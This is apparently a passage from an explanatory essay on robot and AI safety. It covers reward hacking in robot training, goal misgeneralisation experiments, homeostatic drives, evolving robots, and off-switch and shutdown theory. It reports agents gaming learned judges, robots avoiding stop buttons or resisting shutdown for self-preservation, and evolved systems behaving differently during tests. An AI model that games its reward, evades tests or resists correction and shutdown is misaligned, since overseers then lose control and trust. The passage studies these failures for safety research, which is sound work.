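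Some unforeseen solutions were better than the ones people had designed. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the standard design, in which the robot keeps correcting its course with small turns. Many robots instead spun their way to the light. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at high motor speeds, where the standard design failed. It was also less affected by differences between individual robots and less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

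The collection shows that such surprises happen in many kinds of experiment, but it doesn't show how often, because people submitted and selected the most striking stories. It also warns about hindsight bias. Once someone has explained that a tall body can score well by falling, it is easy to think Sims should have expected it.

Recent robot training has produced similar surprises. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2024 case in which researchers trained a simulated humanoid to walk. The simulation ended each attempt when the torso dropped too low, so that poor rewards after a fall would not count against the successful steps before it. But the robot learned a way of moving that exploited a bug in the simulator's physics and did not use the feet at all.

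Learned simulators and learned judges give a policy more errors to exploit. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined networks that predict how a walking robot will move, so that a policy can practise on the predictions. In the simulators with a single network, at most one of 512 practice episodes ended in a fall. When the researchers tested the same policies with physics, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. The simulators had learned from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. The researchers then rebuilt the simulator to make five parallel predictions, and one policy trained in it avoided falling by standing still.

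Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, used AI models that interpret images and text to score a robot's progress on 40 handling tasks, and trained policies on those scores. Policies succeeded at least 50 per cent of the time on only seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini. These judges failed mainly because the policies found movements that looked like progress but didn't complete the task. For instance, a judge might give a fairly good score for holding an object near its target.

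Schroeder and colleagues' own judge reached the same standard on 24 tasks. But when they trained a version of it only on expert demonstrations, some of them played backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. Both this version and the learned walking simulator were trained on too few examples of failure, and the policies trained with them then scored well by failing in ways the networks did not detect.

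Unexpected behaviour in a robot is not always a fault. *SimpleVLA-RL* applied reinforcement learning to a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers observed the model produce patterns of behaviour that were not in its earlier training, a phenomenon they named "pushcut". They also report large improvements in performance.

These cases support Yudkowsky's conditions for predicting an outcome. In the walking and handling experiments, researchers knew what they wanted and had a learning method that was competent at raising a score, but the score did not always measure what they wanted. Although they could have predicted that the score would go up, they could not safely infer that the robot would walk or finish its task.

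### Safety and predictability can separate

A robot is safe for people nearby if it is unlikely to injure them. In this table, "predictable" means that people can foresee the robot's next action. A robot can have both properties, only one of them, or neither, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A bolted-down arm that stops when someone breaks a light beam | The damaged six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues, trying gaits inside an enclosure |
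| **Unsafe** | A heavy humanoid whose emergency stop cuts the power | A heavy humanoid that keeps learning to protect itself among people, with nothing in its goal that counts harm to them |

The six-legged robot is safe because of its enclosure and the physical limits of its body. Nobody knows which gait it will try next, but no gait can hurt someone outside the enclosure. If the robot weighed as much as a humanoid and walked through a crowd, not knowing its next gait would be dangerous.

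A humanoid that loses power when someone presses its stop button is dangerous, even though everyone knows what will happen. Predictability helps because people can learn to stand clear before pressing the button. But it does not help a person who is already within reach, or who has fallen against the robot and needs it to stop.

Replacing that power cut with Long and colleagues' learned stop could make the humanoid both safer and less predictable. The robot would usually come to a standing halt instead of dropping to the floor, but an operator could no longer foresee exactly which steps it would take before stopping, or be sure whether it would fall.

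## Whether discovered goals are harder to control

An operator who stops a humanoid that runs Long and colleagues' learned policy cannot foresee its steps, but does know what it is trying to do, because people chose its goal. With a discovered goal, the operator may not know even that. This is the main worry about Man and Damasio's proposal, and one can write it as an argument with five premises:

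1. Training shows people how a robot behaves, but not what goal lies behind the behaviour.
2. Several different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.
3. Those goals lead to different behaviour in some new situations.
4. A capable robot that has learned the wrong goal will then pursue it competently.
5. People cannot yet reliably read a learned goal or rewrite it.

If all five are true, it seems to follow that discovered goals are harder to control than designed ones.

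### A robot that confuses people with trolleys

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulated hospital and penalise it whenever it comes within a metre of a person. Everyone in the simulator is pushing a steel trolley, the object most likely to dent the robot. By the end of training, the robot keeps its distance every time. Even with a perfect record of its behaviour, the engineers can't tell whether it is avoiding people or heavy objects that could damage it, because either goal would have produced the same record.

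In the real hospital, a loose trolley rolls down a corridor towards the robot, which has a wall on one side and a nurse with empty hands on the other. A robot that had learned to keep clear of people would stay where it was and let the trolley hit it, but one that had learned to avoid damage would steer smoothly around the trolley and hit the nurse. The engineers would then want to find and correct the goal inside the robot, but they would have only a large network of numbers, none of them labelled "people" or "trolleys".

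Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The robot learns a goal that matches the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in a new situation where the two differ. This is different from reward hacking, in which the robot scores well on a faulty reward. Here the reward was correct, and the robot scores badly on it in the corridor.

A homeostatic robot could hit the nurse for a different reason. Its designers would have given it a drive to stay intact, and it would have learned to avoid people because they pushed trolleys that could dent it. Avoiding people would be only an instrumental goal, so the robot would have no reason to keep doing it when that meant getting dented.

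### Experiments with coins, shields and a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

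*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to self-protection. An agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster ran into it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points, but each destroyed the next monster to collide with the agent. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. In these longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

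The agent did shift somewhat towards apples, so it had not simply learned to prefer shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes, because its training had included situations without monsters.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always went the wrong way, the agent followed the guide and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its own rewards. Its skills were intact, but it scored worse than if it had done nothing, which usually earns 0 or 1 in this game. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map.

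More skill could therefore make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions normally help the agent cope with new situations, but if it misjudges which results are good, better predictions help it bring about the wrong ones. If a hospital robot escapes a trolley by moving into a nurse, predicting the trolley's path more accurately would make it better at doing so.

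### How training can miss the difference

Engineers could put nurses without trolleys into the simulator. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training would include too few such cases to reveal the wrong goal. Suppose each training run scores between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different actions in a fraction α of the runs. A robot with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those runs and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy, but it usually finds one whose average score is within a margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that policy can have the wrong goal.

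If the nurse without a trolley appears in one run in 1,000, the damage-avoiding robot's average score is at most 0.001 below the best, so engineers who accept any robot within 0.01 of the best would accept it. In a hospital where this happens in half of all runs, the same robot could average 0.5 below the best.

The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, and training may not produce it. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

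Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against *regret*, the difference between the reward a policy gets in a situation and the highest reward any policy could get there. A second program searches for the situations with the largest regret, and the agent practises on those. Because the robot's regret in the corridor is high, the program would keep sending it there until it learned to spare the nurse. In theory, a policy within 0.01 of the best on this measure falls short of the highest possible reward by at most 0.01 in any mixture of situations the program can create.

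In their experiments, existing versions of this method resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training but did not always prevent it. The method also needs a simulator that can produce a nurse without a trolley, and a reward that is correct in that case. Engineers who had never thought of the case might have neither.

### Wrong but orderly

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated whether agents still behave consistently outside their training. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to find one object, and others learned a second object after the first. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

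Each object had a score for each agent, and the probability that the agent would choose A over B was modelled as σ(score of A − score of B). A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88. If an agent's score for A is 1 above its score for B, and its score for B is 1 above its score for C, it should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The training did not require the agents to be this consistent.

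This is good evidence that agents can pursue something coherent in situations they were not trained for. It also gives engineers some hope, because they can study and predict orderly behaviour. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked well even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

So far this works for coloured shapes in mazes, and simple rules of thumb are unreliable even there. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour, but an agent trained by Langosco and colleagues mostly followed colour. It had learned to find a yellow line, and when offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

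### Robots that fail before they can misuse their skill

These agents all acted in games, and real robots may lose their skill in a new situation before they can use it for the wrong goal. Robot policies do learn the wrong cues. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that policies which take both images and written instructions often make little use of the instruction when the look of the scene already determines what to do. But such a policy may stop working when the scene changes. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained from images alone fitted its training data reasonably well but had almost no success in visually different simulated scenes.

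Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained policies to rely less on incidental features of a scene. On a test of visual robustness, their method raised the average success rate to 69.1 per cent, 11.4 percentage points above the strongest alternative, but the policies still failed nearly a third of the time.

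The fourth premise is therefore weaker for current robots than the games suggest. Many would probably navigate the corridor badly rather than steer skillfully into the nurse. Bad navigation could also hurt her, but as robots become more capable, they should make fewer such mistakes and pursue a wrong goal more skillfully.

Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two failures apart. They compare how likely the observed path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99 per cent for an agent that went to the goal's old location and about 7 per cent for one that got stuck. The calculation was feasible because each possible goal was a single square, and the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in large environments. *A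 Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward without formally specifying how low.

### Reading a goal and rewriting it

Engineers can look inside a network as well as watch what it does. Langosco and colleagues did this with an agent that played the game CoinRun. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher for images from the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

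To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop there. Instead, the actor walked straight through the wall in all 114 cases.

More recently, according to *When Listening Becomes Easier*, researchers have identified features inside robot policies that are associated with memorised trajectories. An engineer could use such a feature to notice when a robot is replaying a familiar movement instead of following an instruction. It would be much harder to find out that a robot avoids people only because they push trolleys. The engineer would have to know how the network represents people and trolleys, and how it would use both representations in untested situations.

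Changing a robot's goal usually means retraining it. Brown and Young found that retraining may not remove the old goal. Agents that learned to find one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second did not have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the second object's new features.

If the hospital robot learns in the same way, retraining it with more people who push trolleys could strengthen its habit of avoiding trolleys and teach it little about people. Engineers would do better to show it people without trolleys from the start. This is an inference from experiments with shapes in mazes, but it fits the CoinRun and shield experiments, in which more varied training greatly reduced or removed the problem.

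The fifth premise is true as long as it includes the word "reliably". Researchers can read parts of a learned policy and can often change its behaviour, but they cannot yet inspect a robot's network and certify what the robot will pursue in an unfamiliar corridor.

### When a means becomes an end

The agent with the shields kept protecting itself after the danger had gone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how a small error in the reward can produce similar behavior. The error is mixing terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else.

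Their example has three states, which could describe an inspection robot. The robot usually waits for work, which neither earns nor costs anything. At each step there is a 1 in 100 chance that a job comes in and the robot goes to its dock. A step at the dock costs 1 in electricity. The robot can then do the inspection, which is worth 100, and go back to waiting. A full cycle averages 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

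Suppose the designers encourage the robot to look after its battery by replacing the penalty for each step at the dock with a reward of 5. A robot that does its job then earns 105 per cycle, or about 1.03 per step. A robot that stays at the dock earns 5 per step, so training would favour staying there for ever. By the designers' real standard, that robot would lose 1 at every step, the worst possible result in this example. Even with a docking reward of only 1, staying at the dock would earn more than working, because the working robot would earn 101 in 102 steps, slightly less than 1 per step.

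The error does so much harm in this example because the robot can stay in the useful intermediate state indefinitely but can return to the valuable state only when a job comes in, which is rare. If jobs came in constantly, the same small bonus might do no harm.

Designers often add rewards for progress on purpose, because they help a robot learn faster. These rewards can also get mixed in when a program learns the reward from people's choices. People comparing two short clips of a robot tend to prefer the one that seems to be leading to a good outcome, even if nothing valuable has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a standard learning method treats this expectation of future reward as reward itself. They cite an agent that learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from such a reward. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the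 top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI system whose owner wants it to shut down. If the system gets credit for steps towards shutting down, it can score higher by staying on and collecting that credit repeatedly. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, though strictly, staying on would still be a means of collecting the credit. The robot at the dock, also hypothetical, is a clearer case of self-preservation as an end, because it is rewarded for keeping itself in working order.

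An agent can learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal, even when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

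### Designed goals go wrong too

An obvious reply to the five premises is that designed goals can be wrong too, because designers often write down the wrong thing. The robot at the dock has a designed goal with this problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* defines a stated reward as "hackable" if it ranks one policy above another that is better by the true standard. The reward for docking fits this definition because it ranks permanent charging above doing inspections.

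*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates mistakes in the stated goal from mistakes in what the agent learns, and adds that both can occur in the same system. For example, the hospital robot's reward could leave out patients in wheelchairs, and the robot could also learn to avoid trolleys instead of people.

Supporters of designed goals can answer that an error in a stated goal is written down, so anyone who looks at the inspection robot's reward can find the 5 and delete it. But designers often discover their mistakes by watching the robot, as Shi and colleagues did with their reward for bracing. People would have to find out about a discovered goal the same way, so the difference is smaller than it seems. The main advantage of a designed goal is that engineers know which line to change once they have discovered a mistake, though they still have to retrain the robot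 and check what it has learned.

A deeper problem with the argument is that the experiments don't compare robots with designed goals to robots with discovered ones. The agents that ignored coins, hoarded shields and collected useless keys all had correct, designed rewards. The experiments therefore show that a learning system can discover a goal of its own even when people have designed its reward. All five premises apply to any robot with a learned policy, including the G1 with its nine penalties.

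The conclusion does hold for a robot that uses a written goal directly. McCrory and colleagues' planner scores each place for the robot's hand by a formula, so changing the formula changes how the planner ranks those places. A designed reward and a homeostatic drive both affect behaviour through training, and the five premises alone do not show that either is easier to control.

The designed reward does have an advantage in testing. The hospital engineers had stated that they wanted the robot to keep clear of people, so they could test for that and notice when it failed. Designers who specify only a drive to stay intact have no stated goal about people to check the robot's behaviour against. They could write separate tests of how it treats people, but they would then be designing part of the goal.

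### Goals that can be satisfied

Pihlakas (2025) argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that homeostatic goals have a safety advantage. Much of the worry about powerful AI concerns machines that try to get as much of something as possible. A homeostatic system has no reason to do more once every need is close enough to its target. For example, a system with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop.

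He also expects that having several needs would keep any one of them from dominating. A robot that spent all its time charging would neglect its other needs, and the penalty grows faster the further each one drifts from its target. He thinks such a system would also accept new targets more easily, because it would not have committed everything to one goal indefinitely.

These are good reasons to prefer a goal with a target to one without a limit, but a bounded need can keep returning. A robot that needs one charge a day needs 3,650 over ten years, so it has a lasting reason to keep its dock available. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that another robot will be using the dock tonight, and that missing a charge would move the robot 30 units from its set point. Blocking the dock might reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent, which would reduce the average deviation by 30 × 0.009 = 0.27 units.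 A robot with nothing else to do would block the dock even for this small gain, unless doing so moved it more than 0.27 units from its set point.

Pihlakas acknowledges that instrumental goals such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks may have no natural limit, but argues that they also bring diminishing returns and become safer alongside bounded goals. The example partly supports him. A robot that lost 0.5 units for annoying its colleagues would leave the dock free, whereas a robot seeking unlimited charge might not. However, the designers would have to include that penalty.

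There is little experimental evidence either way. Pihlakas reports using similar methods for 15 years in software that plans staff schedules, which suggests that the methods are practical but is little evidence about robots that learn. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents are more relevant. Those with a coupled drive kept feeding a partner that was not hungry if they could not observe its energy, so a system meant to stop at "enough" must be able to detect when it has reached that point.

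The results with keys and shields are some evidence against the idea. Spare keys earned nothing, and neither did shields once the monsters were gone, but the agents had not learned to stop collecting them when they had enough. An agent trained on a reward with a limit does not necessarily learn a goal with that limit. However, neither game penalized collecting too much, as a homeostatic reward would. A fair test would train an agent with such a penalty in an environment where it rarely reached its target, then move it to one where supplies were plentiful and see whether it stopped.

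### Robots that are vulnerable, and robots that know themselves

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that people might find it easier to understand agents that share their vulnerability. This seems plausible. People who see a robot back away from a fire can guess why, since they would do the same. They could also guess why a robot with a low battery returns to its dock.

People can use their own needs to predict a robot's behaviour only as far as the robot shares those needs. A robot does not breathe, so it might wait in the doorway of a smoke-filled room while the people inside struggled to get out. It might also avoid a room that people found comfortably warm, because its motors were close to their temperature limit. Familiar behaviour could mislead people into expecting other human reactions that the robot lacks. Researchers could test whether shared needs help by asking people to predict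 what robots with different needs will do, and checking whether the predictions are more accurate when the needs resemble human ones.

A related fear is that a robot becomes dangerous once it has a model of itself. Pivovarov (2026), in *TEVSER*, a theory of how self-regulating systems come to represent themselves, argues that the danger depends on how the self-representation is built and connected to the system's goals. He defines a self-representation broadly, as all the models a system's regulators have of what they regulate. By that definition, even NAO's fall manager has a simple one, because it tracks the robot's centre of mass, but nobody would call NAO dangerous for that reason.

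Some self-knowledge should make a robot safer. *Building a robotic self* proposes a test in which a robot sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, with a hammer above one. The robot can find out which arm is its own by moving a finger, and it should pull its arm away only if the hammer is above that arm. The paper presents self-representation as a source of safety and accountability when robots work with people. But a robot that knows where its elbow is could use this to avoid hitting someone or only to protect the elbow, depending on its goals.

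Pivovarov's claim therefore seems right, but it does not yet help engineers build anything. He offers no new data and leaves principles for designing safe systems to later work. Applying his theory would also raise the problem in the fifth premise again, since engineers would have to inspect how a learned self-model connects to a learned goal.

### Robots that evolve

Robots that evolve would make all of this harder, because the system that does the learning would also change. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues consider machines that reproduce in the real world in *Robot Evolution* (2021). A program would mix or randomly alter the digital plans of successful robots, and a facility would print and assemble their offspring. Eiben and colleagues call this *second-order engineering*, because people design the process that designs the robots. In 2021 they expected robots to begin reproducing and evolving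 at least partly on their own within a decade.

Eiben and colleagues identify three risks. Robots might multiply until they used up space, energy or materials. They might become good at their task in ways that harm people, for instance by cutting up car tires to get rubber. Or they might become so capable that people gradually let them make the decisions, as children do with parents. None of these risks requires a robot with human intelligence. The researchers compare the first to a plague of locusts, in which the harm comes from the number of insects and what they do together.

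Their most practical safeguard is to allow reproduction only in a central facility, which could limit the number of robots, test each new one and stop the process if necessary. Ten robots that doubled in number every month would become 40,960 in a year, whereas a facility limited to building five a day would add at most 1,825.

Eiben and colleagues also consider giving robots built-in values, such as having no wish to reproduce elsewhere, but evolution could remove these values. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing a value on, about 61 per cent of family lines would still have it after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If robots without the value reproduced more successfully, it would disappear faster. They therefore want the facility to check every new robot for the values it is supposed to have.

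Such checks limit the creativity that makes evolution useful. An engineer who rejected every strange design would have thrown out Watson and Ficici's spinning robots, but rejecting only those that failed a safety test might let unsafe designs through, because robots could evolve to behave differently during the test, as Ofria's programs did. Open-ended learning in a single robot presents the same choice, because a rule that allows only approved behaviours also excludes every new solution.

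The choice is less severe if people limit the process and leave the designs free. A cap on the number of robots, or an essential part that only people can supply, restricts the harm without specifying how a robot should move. But a robot can still do harm within those limits, and Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to find ways around some of them. For example, a robot might stop sharing its operating data, so the researchers suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box.

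They also describe how people's attachment to robots could weaken human control. People might give robots with big eyes or appealing sounds extra energy or more chances to reproduce, so evolution would favour those features without any robot intending to manipulate anyone. Operators who had grown fond of such a robot might then hesitate to switch it off.

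## Whether a self-protecting robot lets itself be stopped

An operator who is willing to switch a robot off still needs the robot not to interfere. A robot is corrigible if it is ready to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or switch it off. The law may require a manufacturer to provide a stop button, but the button doesn't make the robot corrigible. If staying intact is one of the robot's goals, it may learn to avoid the places and situations in which people press the button.

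### Staying on as a means and as an end

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces the worry that a machine might resist being stopped to an argument Steve Omohundro made in 2008. Omohundro expected a system with almost any goal to develop some of the same subgoals, including acquiring resources, protecting its goal from changes and avoiding being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this *instrumental convergence*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, a chess computer that aims only to win has a reason to stay on until the game is over.

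Self-preservation of this kind is an instrumental goal, and the reason for it can disappear. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, staying on no longer helps. If a faster robot could take over the delivery, switching the first robot off might even serve its goal better.

Man and Damasio's robot would have self-preservation built in as its highest goal, so it would still have a reason to stay on after finishing a job or handing it to another robot. An observer might find it hard to tell this robot from one that protects itself only to get its job done, since both would go back to the dock when their batteries ran low. Training can also turn a means into an end, as it apparently did with the agent that went on collecting shields.

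Chin points out that how to fix the behaviour depends on where it comes from. If self-preservation comes from a task, designers can change the task, the robot's information, its available actions or its supervision. If self-preservation is a built-in drive, they have to change the drive or give the robot something that outweighs it.

### When stopping means falling

A robot can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if it has no general goal of staying on. A penalty for falling may be enough, because a two-legged robot falls over when someone cuts its power.

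Suppose a humanoid robot earns 1 point a minute for working beside an operator and 0.6 for working at the far end of the hall. The operator cuts the robot's power only when it is nearby, about once every 100 minutes, and each time the robot falls and loses 50 points. Working beside the operator then averages 1 − 50/100 = 0.5 points a minute, so training would favour the far end. The robot would score higher there with any fall penalty above 40 points, even though nobody gave it a goal about the stop button.

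A robot can learn this habit only if its policy controls where it goes and its training includes such stops. A policy that controlled the robot for a whole working day could learn it, but the falling policy of Shi and colleagues could not, because it does not choose where the G1 walks.

The most direct remedy is a stop that leaves the robot standing, as in the Siemens system. The robot then doesn't fall when stopped, and working beside the operator earns the full point again. Designers could instead not penalize any fall that follows a stop command, but then the robot would have no incentive to fall carefully in those cases.

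### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can prevent a human from switching it off. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. It tries to maximise the human's payoff but is unsure how good the action would be for the human.

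Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The human knows which value is correct, and switches the robot off if the action would do harm.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide. This also holds for a more confident robot. If the chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting for the human's decision is worth 9. Only a robot that is certain about the action gains nothing by waiting.

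A robot has less reason to defer to a person who often misjudges when to press the switch. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. For the first robot, waiting is then worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching itself off as long as e is below about 43 per cent. For the more confident robot, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, and acting at once is better when e exceeds about 18 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

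Their general result covers a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's judgement. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as if lightning had struck it. If people's decisions had nothing to do with the value of the action, the first term would be zero and the robot would have no reason to wait.

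Later work supports the importance of uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between how uncertain the robot is and how rational the human is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot without uncertainty would disable its off switch. The robot needs uncertainty to defer, but uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will.

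In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible. The game also assumes that the robot has time to ask. A humanoid can wait for an answer before taking a new route through a hospital, but not while it is falling.

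### Adding a value for staying on

The robot in the off-switch game gains nothing from staying on for its own sake. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a result from the paper, that it also gains a private value s whenever it stays on. Acting at once is then worth −2 + s, because the robot keeps all of s. If it waits and lets the human decide, it stays on only 60 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 6 + 0.6s.

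| Private value of staying on | Acting at once | Letting the human decide | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6 | To defer |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | To defer |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | Neither |
| 30 | 28 | 24 | To act |

The robot stops deferring when s rises above 20, the size of the harm. Acting and deferring have different results only when the action is harmful, because the human allows good actions. In that case, acting gives the robot −20 + s and deferring gives it 0. So the robot lets people stop it only if preventing the harm is worth more to it than staying on. With s at 10, it would defer over a harm of 20 but not over a harm of 5. A robot that places a small value on staying on could therefore let people stop it in an emergency but not when it is about to cause minor damage.

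A penalty for falling has the same effect. If stopping the robot makes it fall and lose 50 points, it compares its options as if s were 50.

The example assumes that the robot counts the human's payoff in full, which makes it more likely to defer. If the robot gives that payoff half weight, as Yoshida and Man's coupled agents did with their partners' needs, it stops deferring at s = 10, and if it gives the payoff no weight, it stops at any positive s. Whether a homeostatic robot defers therefore depends on how much weight its drive gives to people compared with its own survival.

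### Learning as if nobody will stop it again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) deals with a different problem, in which being stopped during training changes what the robot learns. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it back in, so it gets no reward. If each trip counts as one job, going outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted it outside more.

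Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy rather than part of its task. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It would still stop when interrupted, but it would not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether this works depends on how the robot estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, adds the reward for the action to the discounted value of the best action available next. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose going outside earns nothing in itself, and the robot then either carries the box, which earns 1, or is interrupted, which earns 0. Each happens half the time, and the discount is 0.9. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting.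 Sarsa averages the two outcomes and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the value calculation with one that the robot's own policy would have chosen.

"Safely Interruptible Agents", by Orseau and Armstrong, proves that Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa are both safely interruptible, assuming the robot can get from every state to every other and keeps trying every action. A robot that can wreck itself breaks the first assumption. The paper also proves a version for an idealised learner far more capable than any real machine, so high capability does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. It leaves open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe in this way, and Shi and colleagues trained their falling policy with a method of that general kind.

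A humanoid that acts as though nobody will stop it has no reason to avoid positions in which a stop would make it fall, so it may stride quickly past people when a slower gait would let it halt safely. Orseau and Armstrong recognise a similar problem with scheduled interruptions and suggest that it may need a completely different solution. If a robot knows that someone will switch it off at 2 a.m., for example, people would want it to finish its task or put down what it is carrying first.

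### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks more generally what kind of agent would shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, would not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and would otherwise pursue its goals competently.

In his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These options differ only in how likely a press is. Suppose a robot values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 9, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it does nothing, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent it and 90 per cent if it tries to cause it. The options are worth 9.5, 9.9 and 9.1, so the robot tries to prevent the press. If it valued shutting down at 10 and staying on at 9, it would try to cause a press.

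The theorem depends on six assumptions, none of which requires the agent to put numbers on outcomes. Thornley examines whether designers could build a useful agent that violates one of them.

| Assumption | What it means | Could designers drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | Perhaps, but earlier attempts had other failures |
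| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its own next choice and takes it into account | It would be hard for such an agent to be useful |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself | A natural candidate, but hard to train reliably |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good outcomes makes no difference | Perhaps, but it is hard to see how this would help |
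| Transitivity | An agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C | Perhaps, but it is hard to see how this would help |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers | Sensible choices under uncertainty seem to need it |

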